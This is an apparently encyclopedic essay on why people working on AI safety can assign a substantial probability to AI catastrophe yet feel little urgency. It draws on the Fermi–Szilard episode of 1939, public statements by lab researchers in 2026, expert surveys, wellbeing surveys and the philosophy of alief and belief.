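# The gap between stated risk estimates and felt urgency among people working on AI safety

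## Stated risk, felt urgency and action

The gap between stated risk and felt urgency is a mismatch between the probability a person gives to a catastrophe and the fear, dread or drive to act that they feel about it. Many people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) put a substantial probability on AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity, and some of them say they do not feel the danger. Psychologists have studied such mismatches for decades, but mostly in the general public and with hazards such as flying or driving, so their results should be applied to AI experts with caution.

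In early 1939, physicists at Columbia University disagreed about how urgently to treat the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. News had just arrived that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, saw that if each split released further neutrons, the process might sustain itself and make bombs possible. He wanted physicists to keep such work from the Germans, and he asked Isidor Rabi, a Columbia professor, to raise this with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds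 of dying of pneumonia. Szilard wanted precautions at once, and by February 2 he was writing to Frédéric Joliot, who led the rival group in Paris, to propose that nobody publish such work.

The wording is Szilard's own. His editors transcribed it from tapes of interviews he gave around 1960, some twenty years after the event, and it appears in his *Reminiscences* (1968), part of the collection *The Intellectual Migration*. The historian Spencer Weart draws on the same recollections in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Writers on AI risk like the story, and it has changed slightly in the retelling. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligent AI, describes Fermi reconsidering after Rabi's reply, which is not in Szilard's account.

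Fermi did not ignore his ten percent estimate. According to one account that Weart repeats, he had roughly calculated the size of the hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. His colleague Herbert Anderson, in a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics, said Fermi took him into the office and listed on the blackboard the experiments to do. By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found the neutrons, about two for each atom that split. Fermi and Szilard disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

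Each sense of "conservative" has its proper use. Scientists mostly guard against false alarms because a false finding in the textbooks does lasting damage, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) explains. An airline that suspects a serious engine defect delays the flight, because it is more worried about missing a real danger. Fermi was applying the first standard to a decision that arguably called for the second. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard as saying that the two rarely disagreed on scientific matters but disagreed from the start on principles of action. Principles can't fully explain their disagreement, since Byers also notes that Fermi did not believe until about 1941 that anyone could build a bomb. Fermi's ten percent was the chance of a chain reaction, whereas the doctor's ten percent in Rabi's comparison is the chance of dying. Several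 more steps lay between a chain reaction and anyone's death, and Fermi and Szilard probably gave those steps different odds.

### What the terms mean

Fermi's number expressed a credence, which is the degree of belief a person gives a claim, from 0 to 100 percent. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, shows why philosophers want the notion with the example of a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and also that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes every day but would not bet it on fusion. Her two credences capture this difference in confidence, but not how she feels. On Titelbaum's account, belief is a purely representational attitude, meaning that to ascribe it is to describe how someone takes the world to be, without ascribing any emotion. The same is true of credence, so a person who says "20 percent" and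 feels calm has not contradicted herself, though she may be wrong in some other way.

The best-known credence in discussions of AI is p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally includes extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilization, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability. Estimates also cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites one researcher's estimate of about 50 percent with no time limit and another's of 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These two figures alone don't show whether the researchers disagree.

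Surveys have the same problem. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers worded the question in several ways, one of which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from future AI advances, without giving a date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to this version was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. That study put an adapted version of the question to an audience at Harvard University and got a median of about 50 percent before the event began. Its explanations for the difference include the self-selected audience, the two years of AI progress between the surveys, and a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development that the organizers had added to the question. A p(doom) is therefore hard to compare with felt urgency unless the speaker has said what would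 happen, by when and under what conditions.

The speaker also has to endorse the estimate, which means standing by the stated probability of catastrophe on reflection. It is not obvious that Fermi stood by his ten percent. Yudkowsky, in his essay *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), suspects that Fermi made the figure up on the spot and would have said "one percent" had he seen Rabi's reply coming. He grants that Fermi was a great estimator and may have done a proper estimate in his head. But he argues that known physics gave no reason to think a chain reaction unlikely, so Fermi should never have gone as low as ten percent. On this reading, the number was wrong, and Fermi had no considered judgment that his feelings failed to match. One remembered conversation cannot settle the matter, but it does show why to ask anyone who quotes a p(doom) whether they would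 still give that figure after hearing what follows from it.

Felt urgency is the fear, dread or drive to act that a person experiences about a risk, as distinct from the number they give. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) distinguish anticipatory emotions, which are immediate reactions to a risk, such as fear or anxiety, from anticipated emotions, which a person expects to have later, such as regret after a bad outcome. Felt urgency is anticipatory. A researcher may be quite sure that she would be devastated if AI killed her children, and use that expectation in her reasoning, while feeling little now. Her tone of voice is also a poor guide to her felt urgency, since people can speak calmly about fears that keep them awake.

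"People working on AI safety" here includes alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend; evaluators, who test the systems for dangerous abilities and behavior; and policy staff, who draft and argue for rules in companies and government. It also includes the leaders of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Even if these leaders do no safety research themselves, they decide how much staff, computing power and time everyone else gets. Too little urgency may lead an evaluator to write a careless report, or a chief executive never to commission one.

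### Three mismatches

Talk of people who "don't act as if they believe it" runs together three mismatches that can occur separately.

One gap is between the risk a person estimates and what they feel about it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, described something close to this in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). Before 2019 he had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the arguments intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally", and he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". Some of his calm was consistent with his beliefs, because he also thought at the time that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. By 2023 he had shortened that to between 5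 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence, and had also come to feel dread. A clearer example of the gap would be someone who already thought the risk was high and the date near but still felt little.

Feelings and actions can also diverge. Loewenstein and colleagues observe that fear makes drivers slam on the brakes when they should steer into the skid, and that it can immobilize people when they most need strength. People also act despite fear, as when a nervous flyer uses some trick to get herself onto the plane. The equivalent on a safety team might be a researcher who lies awake over the risk and then spends the day on email. Her dread matches her risk estimate, but neither affects her work.

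The mismatch outsiders notice is between stated risk and action. In September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described the public as asking why anyone is racing toward a technology "its own builders believe could destroy us". Some builders may not really feel the danger, but their conduct alone is weak evidence of that, because people can feel a risk as strongly as their estimate warrants and still act in ways that don't match it.

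The Paris physicists of 1939 are a partial example of people who felt alarmed and still declined to take a precaution. When Szilard's friends cabled to ask for a delay in publication, Joliot and his collaborators were, on Weart's account, as alarmed by Hitler's march toward war as the men who sent the cable, but they kept publishing. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, and if others broke it, the French would lose credit for their discoveries and perhaps the money for their research on nuclear power. Joliot also disliked secrecy on principle, and the group doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of German hands. None of these reasons involves a lack of feeling. However, the French also thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, so a lower estimate of the risk explains part of what they did.

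Action depends on credence together with everything else a person wants, fears and expects of others. Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and feels dread to match, but stays in her job because she expects that a less careful person would replace her. She may be wrong about her replacement, or flattering herself, but from outside she looks just like a colleague who feels nothing. Betting raises the same problem on a small scale. Many philosophers tie credence to betting, so that someone with a credence of 10 percent in a claim should accept a price of ten dollars for a ticket that pays a hundred if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* offers the counterexample of a person who is very confident of a claim but hates the anxiety of gambling, and who refuses the bet even at a low price, "and rightly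 so". People can also act on a risk estimate without feeling afraid, as a healthy parent may when buying life insurance.

People's fear can be stronger or weaker than their risk estimates would suggest. Loewenstein and colleagues note that many people strongly fear plane crashes, which they consider highly unlikely, but feel little fear of car accidents, which are more likely. They also quote a specialist who says that patients with anxiety disorders are typically "well aware that there is little or nothing to fear". The same gap exists in someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a thousand but can't sleep for thinking about it, and in someone who puts it at 30 percent but feels little concern. Yudkowsky's essay briefly mentions the less familiar case, in which people call a danger tiny but some part of them doesn't feel that it is. He writes that their beliefs and "aliefs"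 are out of step, using the philosopher Tamar Gendler's word for an automatic state that combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act.

### The expected-loss rule

The usual standard for judging whether a response is proportionate to a risk is expected loss, the probability of a bad event multiplied by how bad it would be. A 10 percent chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people has an expected loss of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 deaths. A precaution that cut the chance to 8 percent would save 20 lives in expectation, and on this rule it is worth taking if it costs less than saving 20 people is worth. The US judge Learned Hand applied the idea to law in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a runaway barge, where he made liability depend on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury times its size, or B < PL. Engineers used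 the same product in a 1975 reactor safety study, and it is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many fields, although several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think it omits things that a risk assessment should include. The rule is least reliable when the probability is minute and the loss immense, and Yudkowsky, for one, refuses to use it there, but 10 percent is far from minute. The rule explains why Rabi would not accept "remote", since a modest probability of a very large loss can justify a great deal of effort. But it is a rule for choosing precautions, and feelings need not follow it. Fear does not have to double when the probability doubles, and people can apply the rule calmly.

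## What people working on AI safety say they believe and feel

Most of what outsiders know about how AI safety staff feel comes from what those staff choose to say in public, and in September 2026 some of them were unusually blunt. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him and the replies of two researchers who still worked there. Evan Hubinger, in the post that contained his estimate of more than 10 percent, wrote that Coxon was correct, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more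 capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how to oversee AI systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

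These statements are less informative about estimates than they first appear, because a person can believe that AI "could" kill everyone whether they think the odds are 1 percent or 50 percent. Only Hubinger gave a number, and his covers the next ten years, whereas Coxon's statement covers the period up to the end of 2029 or 2030. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* says Hubinger's estimate was personal, not a company forecast. Marks also wrote in a personal capacity. The statements are even less informative about feelings, because Hubinger described a belief and Marks's word "concerned" could refer to a high estimate, fear, or both.

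Critics offer a simpler explanation: talk of extinction makes the product sound powerful and raises the company's valuation. If they are right, people don't believe the estimates they give, and there is no gap to explain. But this is hard to reconcile with Coxon's resignation, since he gave up his Anthropic stock by leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs also signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Signing a letter takes little effort and commits nobody to a probability, but it seems unlikely that 1,300 employees of competing companies would ask for a way to slow development as a marketing plan.

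Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, some of the calm that outsiders notice is only in how these people talk, and they may feel roughly what their estimates warrant. Axios's reporting gives this some support. Its reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and found them "increasingly spooked". But Coxon named nobody and didn't say how many people he meant or how afraid they were, so outsiders can't check his claim. It is a good reason not to infer a leader's feelings from an interview, but it doesn't establish much else.

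Coxon's account of the two companies comes closest in these posts to describing the gap. At OpenAI, as Calcalist quotes him, "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he says, the stakes are "well-understood", but staff are locked in a race to get there first, on the theory that no competitor would be as careful. So Coxon thinks the same conduct has different causes at the two companies. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports him as saying that phrases such as "crunch time" and "endgame" have become common inside the labs, which suggests that staff have not lost sight of the stakes.

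"Internalized" is ambiguous. Someone at OpenAI who has not internalized the stakes may accept a 20 percent risk and feel nothing, which would be the gap, but may equally have never considered the risk or have put it at 1 percent. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he knew OpenAI much better, but he had worked in only one part of it and had been outside the company since spring. OpenAI also has at least one prominent exception, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Two days before Coxon's post, Pachocki wrote that an all-out race "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", a line that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes. This doesn't refute Coxon, who said only that "many" had not internalized the stakes.

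Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned is somewhat surprising, because they have the most money and reputation tied up in the company. If self-interest dulled concern, it should dull theirs most. Perhaps they know more about unreleased models. But a company founded by people worried about AI would show the same pattern if the most worried people joined first and were promoted. Without numbers for each rank, the remark is one manager's impression of his colleagues.

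### Convinced, but not frightened

Several well-known people have described the gap in themselves, mostly in accounts from 2023 to 2025, before the alarm of September 2026.

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work behind today's AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. In April 2025 he told CBS News that everything might change within a relatively short time, on a scale never seen before. TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever about the future* quotes him as adding, "It's hard to absorb that emotionally." He was talking about the size of the change, good or bad, and also said he does not despair, but people cite the remark as an admission that he doesn't feel the risk of extinction. In the same round of interviews he put the chance of AI taking over at 10 to 20 percent and called the figure a "wild guess", according to Fortune.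 He then said the best way to understand the danger emotionally is to think of humanity as someone raising a very cute tiger cub. He presumably thinks the percentage alone won't frighten anyone, perhaps including himself.

Hinton's estimate has changed little since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, still gives it as a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within 30 years, and describes him at a New York conference that May as unhurried and often funny. Asked how he compared with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, Hinton answered that Oppenheimer never got the Nobel Prize in physics. Such jokes are poor evidence that he feels calm. He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*), so his public recommendations are consistent with his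 estimate, whatever he feels.

Yoshua Bengio did come to feel the urgency. He had read Stuart Russell's book calmly and had believed that human-level AI was far off, but he lost both the calm and the belief in the same few months. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, and GPT-4 impressed him further. He signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, began reading about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. By the summer of 2023 he was writing that it was "truly horrible" to entertain such thoughts, that his 20-month-old grandchild was often on his mind, and that some days he wished he could brush it all away.

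He attributes his earlier calm partly to self-image. It is painful, he writes, to face the idea that one's work may have contributed to something greatly destructive, and people find comfort in reassuring arguments. He may well be right, but his timeline, his view of the danger and his dread all changed within about half a year, so his account can't show which changed first. The essay also gives reason to be cautious about press reports of feelings. It begins with a BBC headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told the BBC or anyone else.

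Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, described this gap in a 2023 essay. When he first heard of the subject, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Over the following years he read the arguments and came to regard the risk as a big deal, but it did not feel real. When he thought of nuclear war he saw charred cities, and when he thought of a pandemic he saw sores and hazmat suits, but for AI he had "um … nano-bots". At the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center in Oxford where he worked in 2017 and 2018, he once asked a man how he should picture an AI killing everyone. The man said "whirling knives", which did not help Carlsmith picture it.

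Carlsmith's account is better evidence than Hinton's remark or Bengio's memory for two reasons. He describes taking the risk seriously and not feeling it during the same years, so a later change of mind doesn't explain the difference. He also describes other people he met in the field. Some were viscerally frightened or depressed, but "lots" were not, and as far as he could tell, they weren't deliberately protecting their mental health: "their head was convinced, but not their gut". This is one man's informal observation of one social circle, mostly from before ChatGPT, and he gives no count. Still, it is almost the only first-hand report that covers more than the speaker.

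Carlsmith's gut did not stay quiet. When he first used the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 he felt some part of himself react with surprise, although he had expected such progress and would have said so. A few months before writing the essay he had a nightmare about the launch of a new AI system that at once wrote each guest a message showing impossibly detailed knowledge of them. He read his and thought "it's just like they said", and only on waking did he notice that "they" were people who held his own opinions. (He concludes that his gut deserves less weight as evidence than he used to give it, a claim about how estimates should change.)

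### Retirement savings

What people do with their own money may be better evidence of their beliefs than what they say they feel. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. He told Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, that he does not put money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason, saying he expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension, if people are still here at all.

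Nuclear war planning offers a precedent. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on it at the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s. He recalled that he and other young analysts there stayed out of the generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. The analysts evidently believed this forecast, although it did not come true and Ellsberg lived to 92.

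Someone can save for retirement and still believe in the risk. Suppose that $1,000 saved today will buy $4,000 worth of goods at retirement if civilization survives, and nothing if it does not. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent, the expected value is 0.85 × 4,000 = $3,400, so saving is still well worth it. For someone at 95 percent, it is 0.05 × 4,000 = $200, so she may as well spend the money. Most of the estimates quoted so far are close to the first case. Hubinger could pay into a pension every month without contradicting himself, and failing to save is a sign of consistency only for people with estimates near Soares's.

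As Hendrycks's answer suggests, a fully automated economy might make savings unnecessary or worthless without anybody dying, so two people can skip the pension for nearly opposite reasons. The choice also reveals little about fear, since a person can stop saving calmly. But it does show that the estimate has influenced a decision nobody at work was going to check, which a number offered on a podcast does not show. Once the person has told a journalist about the decision, it becomes part of the public case for worry and deserves a little less weight.

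Coxon's resignation cost him more. Anthropic staff must stay six months before any of their stock vests, and he left after four, as he explained in an interview for Axios' *Scoop*. At the time, the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He still has a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI stock, but he gave up his Anthropic stock to act on what he said. He also urged lab researchers to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like", which appeals to felt urgency more than to probability.

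Hubinger and Marks agreed with much of what Coxon wrote and kept their jobs, but for the reasons given earlier, that doesn't show that they feel less urgency than he does. Everyday decisions are just as hard to interpret. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers with social impact, spoke to therapists whose patients mostly work on existential risks. They told her that many of these patients struggle over whether to have children and whether to save for retirement. The risk clearly affects the private lives of people who find these choices hard, even if they eventually decide to do both.

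### Surveys of estimates

The largest surveys of expert opinion ask about probability, not fear. AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known series, which includes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers mentioned earlier. In the 2022 round, Nolan reports, the typical respondent gave 5 percent to extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, but 10 percent when the question was specifically about such an outcome caused by humans losing control of advanced systems. One person couldn't consistently hold both estimates, since losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause the outcome. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, so the difference may be noise. Many respondents may also have had no settled estimate and produced one on the spot, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether their feelings match it.

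These respondents are also mostly unrepresentative of people working on AI safety, since they were surveyed as authors at machine learning conferences and few of them work on safety. A smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), separates out safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 responses, about 10 percent. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and only about 9 percent, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers. Most of those ten came through a single Cambridge fellowship with which Field was affiliated.

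Field asked for agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About 77 percent agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The safety researchers averaged 4.7 on this statement, the academics just under 4 and the industry respondents 3.7. The groups differed much more on the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, with safety researchers averaging 1.6, academics 3.3 and industry respondents 3.6.

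In the survey, 77 percent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that those risks are overstated, which suggests that alarm is less widespread than the first figure alone would indicate. At least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a person can think that researchers ought to attend to a danger that newspapers exaggerate. The "should be concerned" question measures what respondents think is proper for the profession, and a respondent could strongly agree without being worried.

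Field came close to testing whether emotion changes people's views, but did not measure emotion. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read a randomly assigned passage, then rated the same statements again. Field chose one of the passages, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, for its vivid and emotionally resonant scenario of the near future. None of the statements was about whether the reader felt afraid, so a change in the ratings could come from the emotion, the argument or the author's reputation.

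### Surveys of distress

Surveys of wellbeing have the opposite limitation. For an 80,000 Hours episode recorded in June 2026, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, had his team survey people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and related causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

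The median respondent reported six psychological challenges from a list. The most common was difficulty switching off from work, at 68 percent, followed by imposter syndrome (the secret fear of not being good enough) at 60 percent, burnout at 59, guilt at 56, and anxiety or worry at 54. Twenty-nine percent reported depression or hopelessness, although Greenberg found that very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. About 45 percent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an essay by someone who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a shared workplace for many AI safety organizations, also describes a fair amount of burnout there.

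A good number of people in these fields are under strain, so it is wrong to describe AI safety staff as uniformly unmoved. It is less clear that the strain comes from fear of catastrophe. Young people in any competitive profession report imposter syndrome and trouble switching off, and animal welfare campaigners who reported anxiety were probably not thinking about AI. Only 22 percent of respondents chose fear of death, their own or other people's, which is the item closest to felt urgency. That could be a sign of the gap, given what many respondents presumably believe about the future, but the list was of difficulties, so someone who is afraid and coping well might not have chosen it.

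Some respondents also said that their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for saying the work had made them feel better. So a safety researcher who seems calm may once have been terrified and found relief in having something to do. People who never found that relief may have left the field, and a survey of current staff would miss them.

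A single scale would describe Rodriguez's feelings poorly, because she seems to feel too little about the outcome and too much about her part in preventing it. She said in the interview that human brains struggle to fathom the idea that everyone on Earth might die within a decade, and that her own death "doesn't feel real" to her. Yet when Greenberg asked her to imagine a dial that set her level of fear, she said she would turn it down much nearer to zero. She said some of that fear was of disappointing people and of being judged.

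### How common is the gap?

Nobody knows how closely AI safety workers' fear matches their risk estimates, because no published study appears to have asked the same workers both for an estimate they endorse and for how afraid they are. AI Impacts collected probabilities but not feelings, while Greenberg measured distress but reported no question about probability. The two samples barely overlap, and comparing their averages would not show whether the people with high estimates are the calm ones.

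Personal accounts can't show how common the gap is. Suppose that 5,000 people work on AI safety. If 2 percent of them have the gap, that is 100 people, enough to produce the few essays and interviews that are widely quoted. The same few might exist if 80 percent had it. People who notice a mismatch in themselves also have more reason to write about their feelings than people whose fear fits their estimate. Lab employees may keep quiet for the reasons Coxon gave. Several of the best accounts were written from memory by people who had since become more worried, and who may remember themselves as more oblivious than they were. The accounts do show that some people who know the arguments very well have the gap, so ignorance of the arguments cannot be the whole explanation.

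A study of how common this gap is would be cheap to run but hard to interpret. Researchers would have to specify the outcome and the date, ask respondents whether they stand by their figure, and measure fear of that outcome separately from stress about work. They could then find out whether people with higher estimates are more afraid, and whether someone's fear changes when her estimate does. But they couldn't tell whether any one person feels the "right" amount of dread, because there is no agreed amount for an estimate of, say, 20 percent. They would also need to ask more than once. Greenberg points out that even people in deep grief don't feel it all the time. A few days after a death, they may eat breakfast without thinking of it and be overwhelmed by the afternoon. Fear of AI may come and go in the same way, and a single questionnaire would record only how people felt when they filled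 it in.

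## Whether someone who does not feel the risk believes in it

A researcher might say on a questionnaire that she puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20 percent and is calm about it, but her answers could not show whether she believes the 20 percent. People who believe something usually say it, act on it and feel accordingly, and philosophers disagree about how to describe someone who does only some of these. Her belief matters in practice because a researcher who believes in the danger without feeling it needs a way to act on her own estimate, whereas one who doesn't believe in it would first have to be persuaded.

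### The glass walkway

In March 2007, a walkway with a glass floor opened at the Grand Canyon, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. A reporter watched one visitor grip the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, too frightened to move toward the transparent middle. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, points out that people who walk out there must believe the glass will hold, because nobody with the slightest doubt would step onto it. Yet they also respond as if they were at a cliff edge, in a state that Gendler calls an alief and whose content is roughly "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

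The three parts of an alief tend to occur together. On the walkway, the representation is the look of a sheer drop, the feeling is fear, and the behavioral part is a readiness to back away. Visitors need not act on that readiness, and many do reach the middle. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts triggers the alief, and she may not notice.

Gendler rejects several more familiar explanations. The visitors aren't deceiving themselves or anyone else, since they readily say that the walkway is safe. They don't secretly allow for a small chance of collapse, as someone playing Russian roulette allows for a chance of being shot. And they haven't forgotten that the floor is solid, because then they would react more strongly than by hesitating.

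New evidence changes a belief but may not change the alief. If engineers found a crack, visitors would stop believing that the walkway was safe, but a second report that it was sound would not stop anyone trembling. Aliefs depend on associations built up by a person's own experience or her ancestors'. She can weaken them by crossing many times, or avoid the trigger by shutting her eyes, but she can't argue herself out of them. Gendler describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues that shows how little the content of a message may matter. Subjects watched an experimenter pour sugar from a branded container into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were still noticeably reluctant to drink from the cup sweetened from the bottle with the second label, although the label was true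 and they had put it there.

The calm researcher's situation is the reverse, because she believes there is danger while everything around her looks normal. Her colleagues are planning vacations, and the system she thinks may be dangerous is helping to fix a spreadsheet. If this scene triggers any alief, it is something like "ordinary day, helpful program, carry on". She knows that a dangerous AI might look exactly the same, but that knowledge changes her feelings about as little as the engineers' report changes the visitors'.

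The analogy is imperfect, because the visitors have a strong reaction that needs explaining and the researcher lacks one. She may simply have no association between AI and disaster, rather than an alief of safety, since neither she nor her ancestors have lived through such a disaster. Carlsmith seems to have been in this position with his "nano-bots". Wording may matter too. Gendler argues that two phrases can set off different aliefs even in someone who knows that they mean the same thing. A researcher might therefore feel nothing while discussing "existential risk" but flinch at "my daughter is dead", even though she knows that the catastrophe would include her daughter's death.

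Felt urgency can also respond to a cue that the person knows to be false. Gendler, for example, sets her watch five minutes fast. She remembers that it is really 9:40, but seeing 9:45 still makes her hurry. If people can feel urgency because of a time they know is wrong, they can presumably also believe in a deadline without feeling any urgency.

It is less clear that alief is a separate kind of mental state. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, observes that its parts seem to work in sequence, with the sight of the drop making the visitor anxious and the anxiety causing hesitation. The separate steps might explain the behavior better than the bundle does, although Nagel allows that both descriptions can be useful. The sequence is more informative about the researcher because it places the problem at the first step, where nothing she sees makes her anxious.

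The philosophers Glüer and Wikforss raise a more serious difficulty. If an alief explains a deliberate action by supplying the person's reason for it, the alief is hard to distinguish from an irrational belief. If it works in some very different way, what it produces no longer looks like deliberate action. This hardly matters for trembling, which is involuntary. But a researcher who picks a glamorous project over a dull safety test has made a decision, and an alief of normality explains that decision less well than it explains an involuntary response such as her steady pulse.

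### Other accounts of the calm researcher

The simplest alternative explanation doesn't involve alief. *Resisting Aliefs* (Kwong, 2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. The researcher may believe that the risk is 20 percent and also that nothing will happen this month, that panic wouldn't help, and that her own work barely changes the odds. She also wants to sleep and to be good company at dinner. These beliefs and desires explain most of her calm behavior, and an outsider can check the explanation by asking her about them. That makes it a sensible starting point, but it doesn't fully account for someone like Carlsmith, who took the risk seriously for years without feeling it.

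One explanation does not have to cover everybody. In *Alief or belief?*, Albahari (2013) compares two visitors to the walkway, one who steps on hesitantly, with butterflies in her stomach, and a phobic who refuses to step on at all. Both sincerely say that it is safe and would bet on it. In Albahari's view, the hesitant visitor believes only that it is safe, and an alief makes her shaky. The phobic believes both that it is safe and that it is dangerous, because apart from what she says on reflection, she acts and feels just as she would if it were dangerous.

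Albahari's test for telling a belief from an alief has three steps. The first is to state the two sides of the conflict. The second is to identify the side the person sincerely endorses, reasons from and would bet on, which is certainly a belief. The third is to set aside her reflective statements and consider how she would act and feel, given what she wants, if she believed the opposite. If she does act and feel that way, she believes the opposite as well. If the opposite only has some influence on what she does, it is probably an alief.

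By this test, a researcher who feels little but spends her days building tests for dangerous behavior, and would delay a release over a bad result, believes in the danger. A colleague who defends a 20 percent estimate on panels, but otherwise chooses projects and approves releases exactly as if nothing could go wrong, believes both that AI is dangerous and that it is safe. The third step is harder to apply to AI than to a walkway because many choices, such as whether to save for retirement, are the same at 20 percent as at zero. Observers can learn much only from decisions that the two beliefs would settle differently, such as what to do about an ambiguous test result the week before a launch.

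Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* treats a belief as a cluster of tendencies to say, do, think and feel certain things. In an example he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin says so, but also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. A person with only some of these tendencies is in between believing and not believing, so Schwitzgebel would not say simply that the researcher believes in the risk or that she doesn't. That would be like calling a computer stable or unstable when it is more helpful to say that it crashes only after a print job.

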